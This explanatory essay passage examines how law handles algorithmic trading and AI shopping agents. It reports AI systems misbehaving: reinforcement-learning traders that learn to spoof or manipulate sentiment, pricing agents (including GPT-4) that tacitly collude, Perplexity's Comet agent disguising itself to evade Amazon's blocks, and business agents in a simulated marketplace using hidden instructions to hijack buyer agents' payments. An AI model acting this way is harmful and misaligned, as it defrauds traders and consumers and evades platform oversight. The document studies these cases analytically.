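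For a share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, there was about one race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to a light, at least 25,000 times as long. Races made up about 20% of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins.

The average race was worth about half a tick, the smallest step by which a price can change. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost investors around 0.5 basis points of everything they trade, or 50p on £10,000. They put the worldwide total at about $5 billion a year for shares alone. *So, How Do You Measure the High-Frequency Trading Arms Race?*, from the broker Lime, gives a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on the assumptions. The worldwide figures are extrapolations, so they are less certain than the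 London ones.

### Making speed matter less

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then match them at a single price, so arriving first within the interval would bring no advantage.

Suppose a fast trader needs time a to respond to news and a slower one needs a + d, so d is the fast trader's lead. If the news comes more than a + d before the end of the interval, both orders are in time. If it comes less than a before the end, both miss it and go into the next auction together. The lead matters only when the news comes between those two moments, in a window of length d. News that arrives at random falls in that window with probability

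d/T, provided that d is smaller than T.

If the interval is a tenth of a second, a lead of 10 millionths of a second would decide 1 race in 10,000. A share with one race a minute has about 510 races in London's eight-and-a-half-hour trading day, so the lead would decide one roughly every 20 trading days.

Batching also changes what happens in the other 9,999 cases. If five firms all want the share at £10.01 and know that it is worth £10.05, none of them can win by being first, so they have to outbid each other. The price rises towards £10.05, and the market maker keeps most of the 4p it would have lost.

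Defenders of high-frequency trading say it has made trading cheaper. Market makers set their spreads partly to cover losses to better-informed traders. The AFM argues that better predictions reduce those losses, so market makers can quote narrower spreads and keep quoting in volatile periods when human traders would have withdrawn. It gives no measurements, and automated traders also withdrew on 6 May 2010. The argument is plausible for firms that use speed to keep their own quotes up to date. But the races come from firms using speed to trade against other people's outdated quotes, and the same firms often do both. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%, so spreads may still be wider than necessary even if they are narrower than those human dealers offered.

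Batching has drawbacks. The average order would wait half an interval, or a twentieth of a second. A person wouldn't notice, but a firm that buys on one exchange and sells on another would have to wait that long to learn whether its first trade had gone through. A longer interval would make speed matter even less but prolong this uncertainty. An exchange that was the only one to adopt batching might lose business to rivals that trade continuously. Exchanges also have reason to hesitate because they sell fast data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own, which are worth less if nobody needs to be first.

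A speed bump, which delays incoming orders by a fixed time, is a smaller change. The US exchange IEX delays them by 350 millionths of a second. If everyone waits equally long, the orders arrive in the same sequence as before and the fastest trader still wins. IEX's delay is useful mainly because, while new orders wait, the exchange can update certain existing orders whose prices follow the market. Other designs delay only the orders that would take a quote, which gives the market maker time to cancel it. The objection is that she can then withdraw a price when someone tries to accept it, so investors can't rely on the prices they see.

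Neither remedy deals with an advantage in prediction. The AFM reports that competition is moving from speed towards better models and more computing power. It fears that self-learning systems will recognise a pension fund's large purchase from its first few orders and buy ahead of it, or that they will manipulate the market or tacitly collude without anyone intending it. A batch auction would remove a head start of a few microseconds, but a firm with a better model would still bid more accurately, and a longer interval between auctions would give that model more time to compute.

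## Manipulation and price-fixing: rules that require intent or agreement

The Dutch regulator AFM fears that trading systems will manipulate markets or collude without anyone intending it. Existing law often does not forbid this, because some rules prohibit an act only if the person had a particular state of mind or had made an agreement. The drafters of these rules could assume that anyone who placed a deceptive order had a plan, and that rivals who kept prices high together had probably talked, so investigators looked for evidence of the plan or the conversation.

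### What makes an order a spoof

Traders cancel orders all day, usually because the price has moved, so US law defines spoofing by the trader's purpose. A trader spoofs if she places an order "with the intent to cancel" it before it trades. For example, a spoofer who wants to sell places large bids just below the market price. Other traders see what looks like demand and raise their own bids. She then sells to them and cancels hers. A trader who placed the same bids in good faith and then changed her mind has not spoofed. The CFTC's guidance on the ban, *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), requires intent "beyond recklessness".

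Proving intent was manageable when the suspect was a person, even one who used software. Michael Coscia, a futures trader, commissioned two programs that placed small orders on one side of the market and large ones on the other. The appeal judgment, *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017), describes one round in copper futures. Coscia offered five contracts slightly above the market price and placed large bids at rising prices until somebody bought the five. He then offered 184 contracts at falling prices, bought five back one price step lower, and cancelled the rest. The round took two-thirds of a second, and he repeated it tens of thousands of times over about ten weeks in 2011, making $1.4 million.

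The programs' designer testified that Coscia had asked for something that acted "like a decoy". The programs cancelled each large order after a few milliseconds, when it began to fill, or when the small order was complete. Records from one exchange were consistent with this testimony, showing that Coscia traded on 0.5% of his 24,814 large orders, while about 52% of his 6,782 small orders were filled. An official of the exchange said that traders normally place orders of roughly the same size and cancel them at a consistent rate.

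When Coscia was asked earlier why only the large orders had these rules, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed." The jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. His answer was weak because he had commissioned the program. A firm whose software had learned the same trading pattern by itself could give that answer truthfully. The exchange's records would look the same, but no designer could testify that the large orders were meant as decoys.

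### A learner that found spoofing

Trading software can learn to manipulate markets. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015), an early model, gave a simulated trader a list of moves that included manipulative buying and selling, and examined when those moves would be profitable. In *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022), the list did not include manipulation, so the agent had to combine ordinary actions to manipulate the market.

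Byrd's simulated stock market had 1,010 traders besides the agent. Five hundred bid at random around private estimates of the share's value, and 500 traded when the price differed from their estimates. The other ten were fast traders who predicted price moves from the order book, so they were the ones a false bid could fool. The agent could buy at once, place a bid slightly below the best price, refresh or cancel its bids, sell its shares, or do nothing. It learned by trial and error, with a reward equal to its trading profit minus a small charge for each message to the exchange. Byrd trained it for ten simulated days and then evaluated it over ten more.

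Byrd built a recogniser to judge what the profit-seeking agent had learned. The recogniser is a neural network that scores a sequence of 20 actions from 0 (honest) to 1 (spoofing). He trained it on traders he had programmed to spoof or to trade honestly. Its only inputs were whether each action was an order or a cancellation, and whether it concerned buying or selling. In a test on about 520,000 new sequences, it flagged 36 honest ones as spoofing and missed one case of spoofing. The profit-seeking agent's average score was 0.755, close to the 0.842 of a policy that Byrd had written to spoof.

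He then used the recogniser during training. One method replaced the agent's profit r on a successful trade with

r′ = r × (1 − Θ),

where Θ is the recogniser's score. A $1,000 profit with a score of 0.9 counted as only $100. The other method marked down each possible action according to the score it would produce, before the agent chose.

| Agent | Recogniser's average score | Agent's mean daily profit | Order-book traders' mean daily result |
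|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting bids or cancellations allowed | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Free to use every action | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Trained with reduced rewards | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Trained with marked-down actions | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

The guided agents earned about a third as much as the free agent. Byrd concludes that they stayed profitable without spoofing, but the last column gives some reason to doubt this. They earned about 50 times as much as the agent that could not spoof, and the order-book traders lost nearly 50 times as much to them. Some of the extra profit may come from legitimate use of waiting bids. The agents may also have found a kind of manipulation unlike Byrd's examples. The recogniser's low score cannot rule this out, because the training rewarded any behaviour that scored low. Byrd acknowledges that the method can inhibit only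 behaviour the recogniser detects.

*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) describes a later experiment in which a trading agent could also post on social media. The agent chose how many shares to trade and set a number that controlled the tone of the posts, which a language model then wrote. A second simulated trader bought and sold according to the mood of those posts. The agent was instructed only to maximise its reward and was not told what the number did. Its average profit rose by 50% when it could post.

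That result is weaker than the spoofing one. The gain was about $270 per trial, but results varied widely. If the trials were independent, the gain would be only 1.4 standard errors above zero. The second trader's losses grew by only about $2.50, so fooling that trader cannot directly account for most of the gain.

### Prices that rise without a conversation

Price-fixing law requires an agreement rather than a purpose. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Supreme Court required evidence of "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". The best evidence is a recording or an insider's testimony. In the 1990s the FBI filmed producers of lysine, an animal feed additive, meeting in hotel rooms to divide up the world market. Without such evidence,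 a plaintiff has to show that the companies' behaviour would make little sense without an agreement.

Two petrol stations that watch each other's signs and decline to undercut each other do not break the law. This gap in the law seemed tolerable because people struggle to keep prices high for long without talking, especially when there are more than two or three sellers.

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether software has the same difficulty colluding. Two programs sold similar products in a simulated market. In each round, each program chose one of 15 prices, given only the two prices from the previous round. Like Byrd's agent, the programs learned by trial and error from their own profits. They could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate.

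The study measured the result as

Δ = (π − π_C) / (π_M − π_C),

where π is a program's average profit, π_C the profit under ordinary competition and π_M the profit if one monopolist set both prices. Δ is 0 under full competition and 1 under perfect collusion. It came out between 0.7 and 0.9 for most settings of the programs, and was still above 0.5 with four sellers.

High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn to compete. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, and over the next few rounds both prices climbed back to the old level. In the study's main example, a seller earns 0.34 per round at the monopoly price and 0.22 under competition. It can earn 0.41 for one round by undercutting a rival at the monopoly price, but a single round of retaliation costs it more than it gained. A program that has learned that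 undercutting brings retaliation therefore earns more by keeping its price up.

The main criticism is that this takes too long, often hundreds of thousands of rounds. At one price change a minute, 500,000 rounds take almost a year, and at one a day, almost 1,400 years. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, examined how the algorithm works and found no immediate reason for alarm. Both sellers also ran the same algorithm, which real rivals might not. The algorithm's design matters too. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, found much lower prices when a program also worked out what its other possible prices would have earned.

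A company could train its program in a simulation before using it, although the simulated rival might behave differently from the real one. The objection about time is weaker for language models, because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put models including GPT-4 in a similar market for 300 rounds and asked them to make a profit. Pairs of GPT-4 agents soon charged more than the competitive price. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far prices rose above that level, and some agents' written plans mentioned avoiding a price war. The paired agents still used the same algorithm, but that may be realistic if many sellers rent their agents from the same few companies.

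Evidence from real markets is less controlled. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations. When two competing stations both appeared to have adopted pricing software, margins rose by 28%, but margins did not change when only one had. The rise began about a year after adoption, as one would expect if the software was learning. The researchers inferred adoption from changes in how each station set its prices, and they could not inspect the software or rule out another cause.

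On Amazon's marketplace, sellers get a similar result from software that does not learn. *Algorithmic Pricing Facilitates Tacit Collusion* (Musolff, 2022) documents sellers whose programs undercut rivals during the day and returned to a high price at night, which prompted the rivals' programs to raise their prices too.

### Who has to have agreed

Existing price-fixing law works when people make the agreement and software only carries it out. David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's marketplace, agreed on prices with his competitors and wrote code to keep his own in line. In *United States v. Topkins* (2015), he pleaded guilty under the Sherman Act and agreed to pay a $20,000 fine. In 2016, Britain's competition authority fined Trod, another poster seller, £163,371 for an agreement with a rival that both had built into their pricing software.

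The case of RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords, is harder. RealPage drew on confidential data from competing landlords, so a landlord might follow advice based on what a rival's tenants pay without ever speaking to that rival. The Department of Justice and several states sued RealPage in 2024, arguing that landlords who shared data with the company and used its recommendations were cooperating through it.

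The cases have mostly ended in settlements. In November 2025, RealPage agreed with the Department of Justice to stop using competitors' confidential data to set current rents, and to train its models on that data only when it is at least 12 months old. The states are continuing their own claims against the company (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). Nine of them settled with LivCor, a large landlord, for $7 million (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*). In a separate class action by renters, a federal court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

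The settling companies deny wrongdoing, and according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the court has not decided who is right. Landlords therefore know what RealPage may no longer do, but not whether sharing a pricing service counts as an agreement. One appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, partly answered that question in *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), in which guests accused Las Vegas hotels of inflating room prices by using the same software. The court ruled for the hotels because each had bought the software independently and the guests no longer claimed that it pooled the hotels' confidential data.

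California and New York have changed the rules. Since January 2026, California has banned using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy or coercing anyone into adopting the price it recommends. Complaints there also no longer have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action, which makes such cases easier to bring. New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only housing but goes further. A landlord breaks it by knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that coordinates between owners, so prosecutors can focus on the software instead of looking for conversations between landlords.

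If each seller runs its own agent and the agents converge on a high price, as in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, there is no agreement for Section 1 of the Sherman Act to prohibit. EU law also requires an agreement or a "concerted practice", which involves some contact between the companies. California's new ban on shared algorithms still requires a conspiracy. Lawmakers could prohibit the high price itself, but a judge would then have to decide what the competitive price was, and a high price may only mean that goods are scarce.

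The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has one broader power, over "unfair methods of competition", which does not require an agreement. Its 2023 complaint against Amazon, which relies on that power, alleges that a program called Project Nessie predicted when other retailers' software would match a price rise, then raised Amazon's prices in those cases. Amazon disputes this description and says it abandoned the program years ago. Even if the FTC wins by showing that Amazon exploited its rivals' software on purpose, a court could still rule differently on two agents whose owners had only asked for profit.

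### One spoofing agent under other rules

The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, raised the question of who should answer for such agents at a forum on 28 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026). The AFM's proposal for a named sponsor would identify a company to hold responsible, but would not define what that company must have done wrong.

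Suppose a firm trains an agent like Byrd's to make a profit and lets it trade futures. On Monday the agent starts placing large bids that it always cancels. On Thursday the exchange warns the firm, which leaves the agent running for another week.

Under the present ban, Monday's trading is probably not spoofing, because no person intended to cancel those bids. After Thursday, the managers know what the agent does and choose to continue. A prosecutor could argue that they now intend the cancellations, just as Coscia intended his. A rule based on the deployer's knowledge would clearly cover the second week, but it would not cover the first three days.

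A recklessness rule might cover those days too. Congress put one next to the spoofing ban, for disorderly trading while an exchange sets its closing price. The CFTC defines recklessness there as a departure from ordinary care so great that it is hard to believe the person was unaware of what she was doing. A specialist firm that knew of Byrd's results and put no check on cancelled orders might meet that definition on Monday, but a small firm that had rented its agent might not, because it could truthfully say it had never heard of software learning to spoof. The standard also gives firms some reason to avoid studying their agents closely.

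If the firm had a duty to test the agent, it would have breached that duty before Monday, and an investigator could prove this from the firm's records without proving anyone's intent. But trading firms often test a strategy on recorded prices, and that test would miss this agent's spoofing. Recorded traders do not react to a false bid, so spoofing earns nothing and the agent has no reason to do it. Byrd used simulated traders because they could react. He suggests that regulators recommend or require firms to run several recognisers together. It would help if the examiner kept at least one secret, so that no developer could train an agent to satisfy it.

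An agent that keeps learning can also change after it passes its tests. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) therefore proposes continuous checks. A module beside each model would act within milliseconds, and the firm, the regulator and independent auditors would carry out further checks. These might stop the agent on Monday morning. But if every check missed it, a firm that had done all the required testing would owe nothing, and the traders the agent had misled would bear the loss.

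Liability for effects would make the firm pay for both weeks, whatever it knew or tested. The same statute also has a precedent for this, a clause that forbids traders to buy above the lowest available offer or sell below the highest available bid. Kluchenek (2013), in *Deterring Disruption*, reads that clause as strict liability, which requires no proof of intent. The clause is workable because anyone can compare a trade with the best price on the screen. There is no similar check for a cancelled bid, so lawmakers would need another way to tell a spoof from a change of mind.

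One possible measure is a ratio from Coscia's trial, the average size of a trader's orders divided by the average size of those that were filled. Ripple gives it as about 1,600% for Coscia and between 91% and 264% for other traders. A limit of 500% would have caught him. But a profit-seeking agent that is fined for exceeding 500% will learn to stay just below it, and some honest market makers may exceed it on days when the news keeps changing.

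Lawmakers could instead make the firm compensate traders for the harm. Byrd can measure that harm in a simulation by rerunning the day without the agent and comparing everyone's profits, but a court would have to estimate how prices would have moved. It would sometimes make an honest firm pay for a price movement it did not cause. That risk may be acceptable if the firm only has to repay money. A prison sentence like Coscia's would be much harder to justify for a manager who neither planned the bids nor knew about them.

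## Online marketplaces: who is acting when an agent shops

People investigating a trading agent can at least see which firm's account it used. An online shop sees a customer's account, password and saved card. Until recently, these were good evidence that the customer herself was shopping, but now an AI agent may be using them to shop in her name.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a woman asks an agent in her web browser to buy a new filter for her water jug, for less than $40.

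When a customer's agent shops for her, she is already logged in to her account. A password is supposed to show that the account holder, or someone she trusts, is present. The shop can also hold the customer to its terms because she accepted them when she opened the account, but it can't hold the company that built her agent to them unless that company accepted them too.

The agent then searches for the filter. Marketplaces rank products partly by what customers click on, since people rarely open a page that doesn't interest them. An agent that opens 20 pages to compare prices leaves 20 clicks that show nothing about her taste. It may also ignore suggestions based on her past orders. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon complains that agents bypass its personalisation in this way.

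Some marketplace search results are adverts, and sellers usually pay for them by the click. Suppose a click costs $1 and one human click in ten leads to a sale, so each sale costs the seller $10 in advertising. If half the clicks come from agents that buy once in 50 clicks, 100 clicks bring six sales instead of ten, and each sale costs the seller about $17. A marketplace that wants to keep its advertisers has to identify agents' clicks and not charge for them. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* puts Amazon's 2025 advertising revenue at about $68.6 billion.

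The agent reads reviews to choose between two filters. Reviews were useful because writing one took some effort, and most people only bothered if they had used the product. Software can write hundreds with little effort. Since October 2024, an FTC rule has prohibited reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, but a marketplace still has to spot them. A "verified purchase" label doesn't help if the agent buys the filter and then makes up a review in its user's name, because the purchase is real.

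Fraud checks at checkout look for signs that a stranger is using the card, such as an unfamiliar device or an unusually quick path to the payment page. An agent running on a shopper's own computer uses a familiar device but moves suspiciously fast. A thief's agent on a hijacked computer would look much the same.

Suppose the filter the agent ordered doesn't fit. Shops can afford generous return policies because returns are tedious, so most people order only what they expect to keep. An agent could order three filters and fill in the forms to return two. If the shop wants to know why the agent ordered the wrong filter, it may not be able to find out on its own. HaystackID, a company that handles digital evidence, points out that the records may be divided between the user's device, her account and the AI provider's systems.

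### How Comet shopped on Amazon

Amazon and the AI search company Perplexity have been arguing about such purchases since 2024. According to Retail Insight Network's summary of Amazon's complaint, a Perplexity tool called "Buy with Pro" was placing orders that November through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon asked Perplexity to stop using agents in its store. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Perplexity agreed, then started again when it released its Comet browser.

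Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The browser carries out those instructions on Amazon's site, inside the user's account.

Browsers identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. In its complaint, Amazon alleged that Comet falsely identified itself as Google Chrome (PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). Amazon also said that Perplexity released new versions to avoid detection after Amazon noticed Comet in August 2025.

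On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently and told it to stop (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Four days later, Amazon sued under both the main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and a similar Californian law. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and obtains information from it.

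Judge Maxine Chesney called it a close question but granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending trial, on 9 March 2026. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which involved a company whose users had voluntarily shared their Facebook logins with it. The appeals court held that Facebook could still withdraw the company's access, and that the company broke the CFAA by continuing after a cease-and-desist letter (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). On that reasoning, a shop can refuse an agent access even if the customer has authorized the agent.

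The injunction barred Perplexity from using agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there (eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*). The injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit appeals court paused it on the day it was due to start (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

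### Amazon's case and Perplexity's

Amazon argues that a company that buys things for other people should say so and accept a refusal. Food delivery apps deal openly with restaurants, and online travel agencies do the same with airlines. A shop that can't tell which visits come from agents can't decide which agents are safe, fix one that misbehaves, or bill its advertisers correctly. If a badly designed agent empties a customer's account or buys the wrong thing, the customer will probably complain to Amazon first.

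Amazon also considers the Assistant more than a convenient part of a browser. The user says "find me a filter", but Perplexity's servers choose which pages to open and which buttons to click. Amazon therefore regards the Assistant's actions as Perplexity's, and the user as only an intermediary through whom Perplexity enters the store.

Perplexity replies that customers have always chosen their own browsers, and that a browser also acts for them when it fills in an address or a card number. Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* summarizes its position as holding that an agent inherits its user's permissions. On this view, a user who may look at her account and buy a filter may also have software do it. Perplexity also says that none of its computers contact Amazon's. In its April brief, it warned that Amazon's reading would let platforms use a criminal statute against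 competing technology that their own users had installed (PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026)).

The Knight First Amendment Institute raised the same worry about tools unrelated to shopping. It told the court that journalists and researchers study platforms with scrapers and browser extensions, which often work through accounts that volunteers share. If a platform can turn this work into hacking by objecting to it, the platform can stop investigations of itself.

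Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep other companies' agents out, since they don't look at adverts. In May 2026 it built its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, into its search bar (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push*, 2026). Another Amazon agent, "Buy for Me", completes purchases from other retailers inside Amazon's app (PYMNTS, *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand*). In January 2026 some small retailers told CNBC that Amazon was offering their goods this way without their agreement, which seems inconsistent with Amazon's view that other businesses should be asked first.

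None of this refutes Amazon's argument about disclosure, but Amazon wants to decide both whether agents must identify themselves and whether to admit them. It already uses a file called robots.txt to ask named bots to stay away, and Modern Retail (2025) reported in November that Amazon had added the agent ChatGPT uses to fetch live information. The file has no legal force (EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*), so it stops only agents that identify themselves and comply. Perplexity kept its access for longer by not identifying its agent. Developers have little reason to identify their agents as long as shops can refuse any that do.

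### The user accesses the site

At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, as quoted on the investor site Stockopedia.

On 4 August 2026 the court chose a different analogy and lifted the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out its reasoning. The judges found that only the user's browser communicates with Amazon's servers, and that Perplexity's servers do not. They also decided that the user accesses the site with the Assistant's help, rather than Perplexity accessing it through the Assistant. The Assistant itself could not be the one accessing the site, they reasoned, because the statute's "whoever" means a person and, "[h]owever advanced the Assistant currently is, it is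 a tool, not a person."

Because the CFAA is also a criminal law, the judges resolved doubts against liability. They worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminals for helping Perplexity gain access. They also thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, Amazon had claimed, for example, that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product. The court said an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

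The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had filed a brief supporting Perplexity, called this the right result legally and technically. It is a natural reading of an anti-hacking law. But calling the Assistant a tool doesn't settle whose tool it is, because the user chose the goal and Perplexity's servers chose the steps. The court gave most weight to the route the messages took, so an agent that ran on a server in a data centre and bought the same filter for the same woman might get its developer into legal trouble. For algorithmic trading, by contrast, ESMA looks at whether a computer made the choices.

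The judges kept their ruling narrow. They wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They left open whether a developer with more control over its agent would itself be accessing the site. They also did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation, or whether Amazon had suffered the $5,000 loss that the CFAA requires (ZwillGen, *Web Scraping Digest*, 2026). The ruling concerned only the injunction, so the case went back to Judge Chesney.

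Amazon can still bring claims based on contract, trespass or other wrongs, and the court notes in a footnote that its ruling does not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. Such claims can succeed even when a hacking claim fails. The data company hiQ won an important CFAA ruling against LinkedIn in 2022, then lost on the user agreement and accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction. It was Perplexity's users who accepted Amazon's terms, so the ruling that cleared Perplexity of "access" may have left them more exposed. Suing customers for buying things would embarrass Amazon, but it could close their accounts.

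### Back to contract

In August, Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling weakened website owners' control over "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost's *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent* (2026)). The court refused on 10 September.

On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Constantin reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The August ruling depends on what those servers do, so it will help Perplexity much less if Amazon can prove that the judges were misinformed about them.

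Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture customers' login details. Meta said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon got a notice that an unauthorised agent had violated the conditions they had accepted. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

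Amazon can use a technical block without a judge's approval, but only if it can recognise the agent. The poker sites are in the same position, since they can ban any bot they find.

### Ticket bots

Concert promoters have fought shopping software for much longer. In 2007 Ticketmaster won a case against RMG, a company whose software let ticket brokers quickly buy scarce seats. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls that RMG's customers apparently ran the software themselves while RMG helped, for example by sending their requests through many internet addresses. He asks whether the Ninth Circuit's reasoning implies that Ticketmaster should have pursued only the customers. The old case may instead suggest that Amazon can still win on other grounds.

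Congress dealt with tickets separately in the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016, which covers public events at venues with room for more than 200 people. The Act forbids bypassing a security measure that a ticket seller uses to enforce its purchase limits or its rules on the order of buying. It also forbids selling tickets obtained that way if the reseller took part in the violation or should have known about it. The Act therefore allows a bot that respects every limit and may prohibit a person from evading one by hand, although people often describe it as a ban on ticket bots.

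The FTC brought no case for four years. In January 2021 it announced settlements with three New York brokers that had used automated software and hundreds of accounts to buy more than 150,000 tickets. The penalties came to $31 million, but the FTC suspended all except about $3.7 million because the brokers could not pay. It brought its next case in 2025.

In March 2025 President Trump ordered the FTC to enforce the Act rigorously. In August it sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland ticket broker, alleging that the firm and its affiliates had bought almost 380,000 tickets in just over a year. For one Taylor Swift concert with a limit of six tickets, the FTC said, they used 49 accounts to buy 273. That is an average of 5.6 tickets per account, so they could have bought that many without any single account exceeding the limit. The company denied using bots and had already gone to court to argue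 that the Act did not cover its business. In September the FTC and seven states also sued Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation, alleging that they knowingly let brokers evade the limits and then earned fees when the tickets were resold. Live Nation disputes this.

Under the Act, it doesn't matter whether a person or her software was buying, so the question that divided the judges over Comet doesn't arise. The Act wasn't meant to stop a fan whose agent buys two seats within the limit, though she may have a problem if the agent solves a puzzle designed to keep software out. The Act doesn't provide a way to connect 49 accounts to one buyer. Ticketmaster is supposed to investigate those accounts, but like a poker site, it earns money from them.

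### What agents buy

Courts can argue about who is shopping without asking whether the agents shop well. Researchers have started to test that, mostly in simulated markets.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal et al., 2025) describes the best-known simulated marketplace for AI agents, built by Microsoft researchers. In the experiments, 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents that sold restaurant meals or home repairs. Each customer agent received a request, searched for suitable businesses, exchanged messages with some of them, and paid for one of the offers. The researchers knew what each customer wanted and how much they would pay, so they could add up how much the customers gained.

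The best models came close to the highest possible gain when the search tool gave them the right businesses, but did worse when they had to search for themselves. When the researchers raised the number of search results from three to 100, GPT-5's score fell from about 2,000 to 1,400, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 1,800 to 600. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they had found.

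All the models also tended to accept the first offer they received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying quickly was worth 10 to 30 times as much to a business as making a better offer. This is odd, because people take the first decent quote when they are tired of looking, and software doesn't get tired. If buyers' agents behave like this in real markets, sellers will spend money to answer first, much as trading firms do to reach the exchange first.

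Some of the business agents tried to cheat by inventing credentials, faking popularity or giving hidden instructions to the buyer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these tactics, but GPT-4o and some smaller models could be made to send every payment to the cheating agent. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these results are a poor guide to how today's agents would behave. However, anyone can run the same market with a new model.

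In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop and randomly changed each product's position, price, rating and labels to measure how these affected an agent's choice. All the models favoured the top row, but they favoured different columns. The agents avoided products marked as sponsored, a label that lets people discount adverts if they wish, and preferred those the shop had endorsed. Sellers may respond by writing for agents instead of people. In the experiment, some sellers won a much larger share of sales through small changes to a product's description, which another AI had designed to appeal to the buying agents.

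In *Project Deal*, a 2026 experiment by Anthropic, Claude models bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees, agreeing 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. Anthropic found that people with a stronger model got better prices, and that those with a weaker one did not notice they were doing worse. The traders were colleagues exchanging things like used bicycles, so the experiment is a poor basis for estimating how much more a customer with a weak agent would pay when facing a professional seller's pricing software. But a shopper can't easily compare the deal her agent got with the one a better agent might have got, so a bad agent could keep its customers for a long time.

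### Signing for the agent

Several companies have published protocols, shared technical rules that let an agent identify itself and show that a buyer approved the purchase. In Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, the agent's developer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the shop checks the signature with the public key. The signature can't be faked by typing in another name, as a user-agent string can. It is valid only for a short time and for one site, so a thief who copies it gains little.

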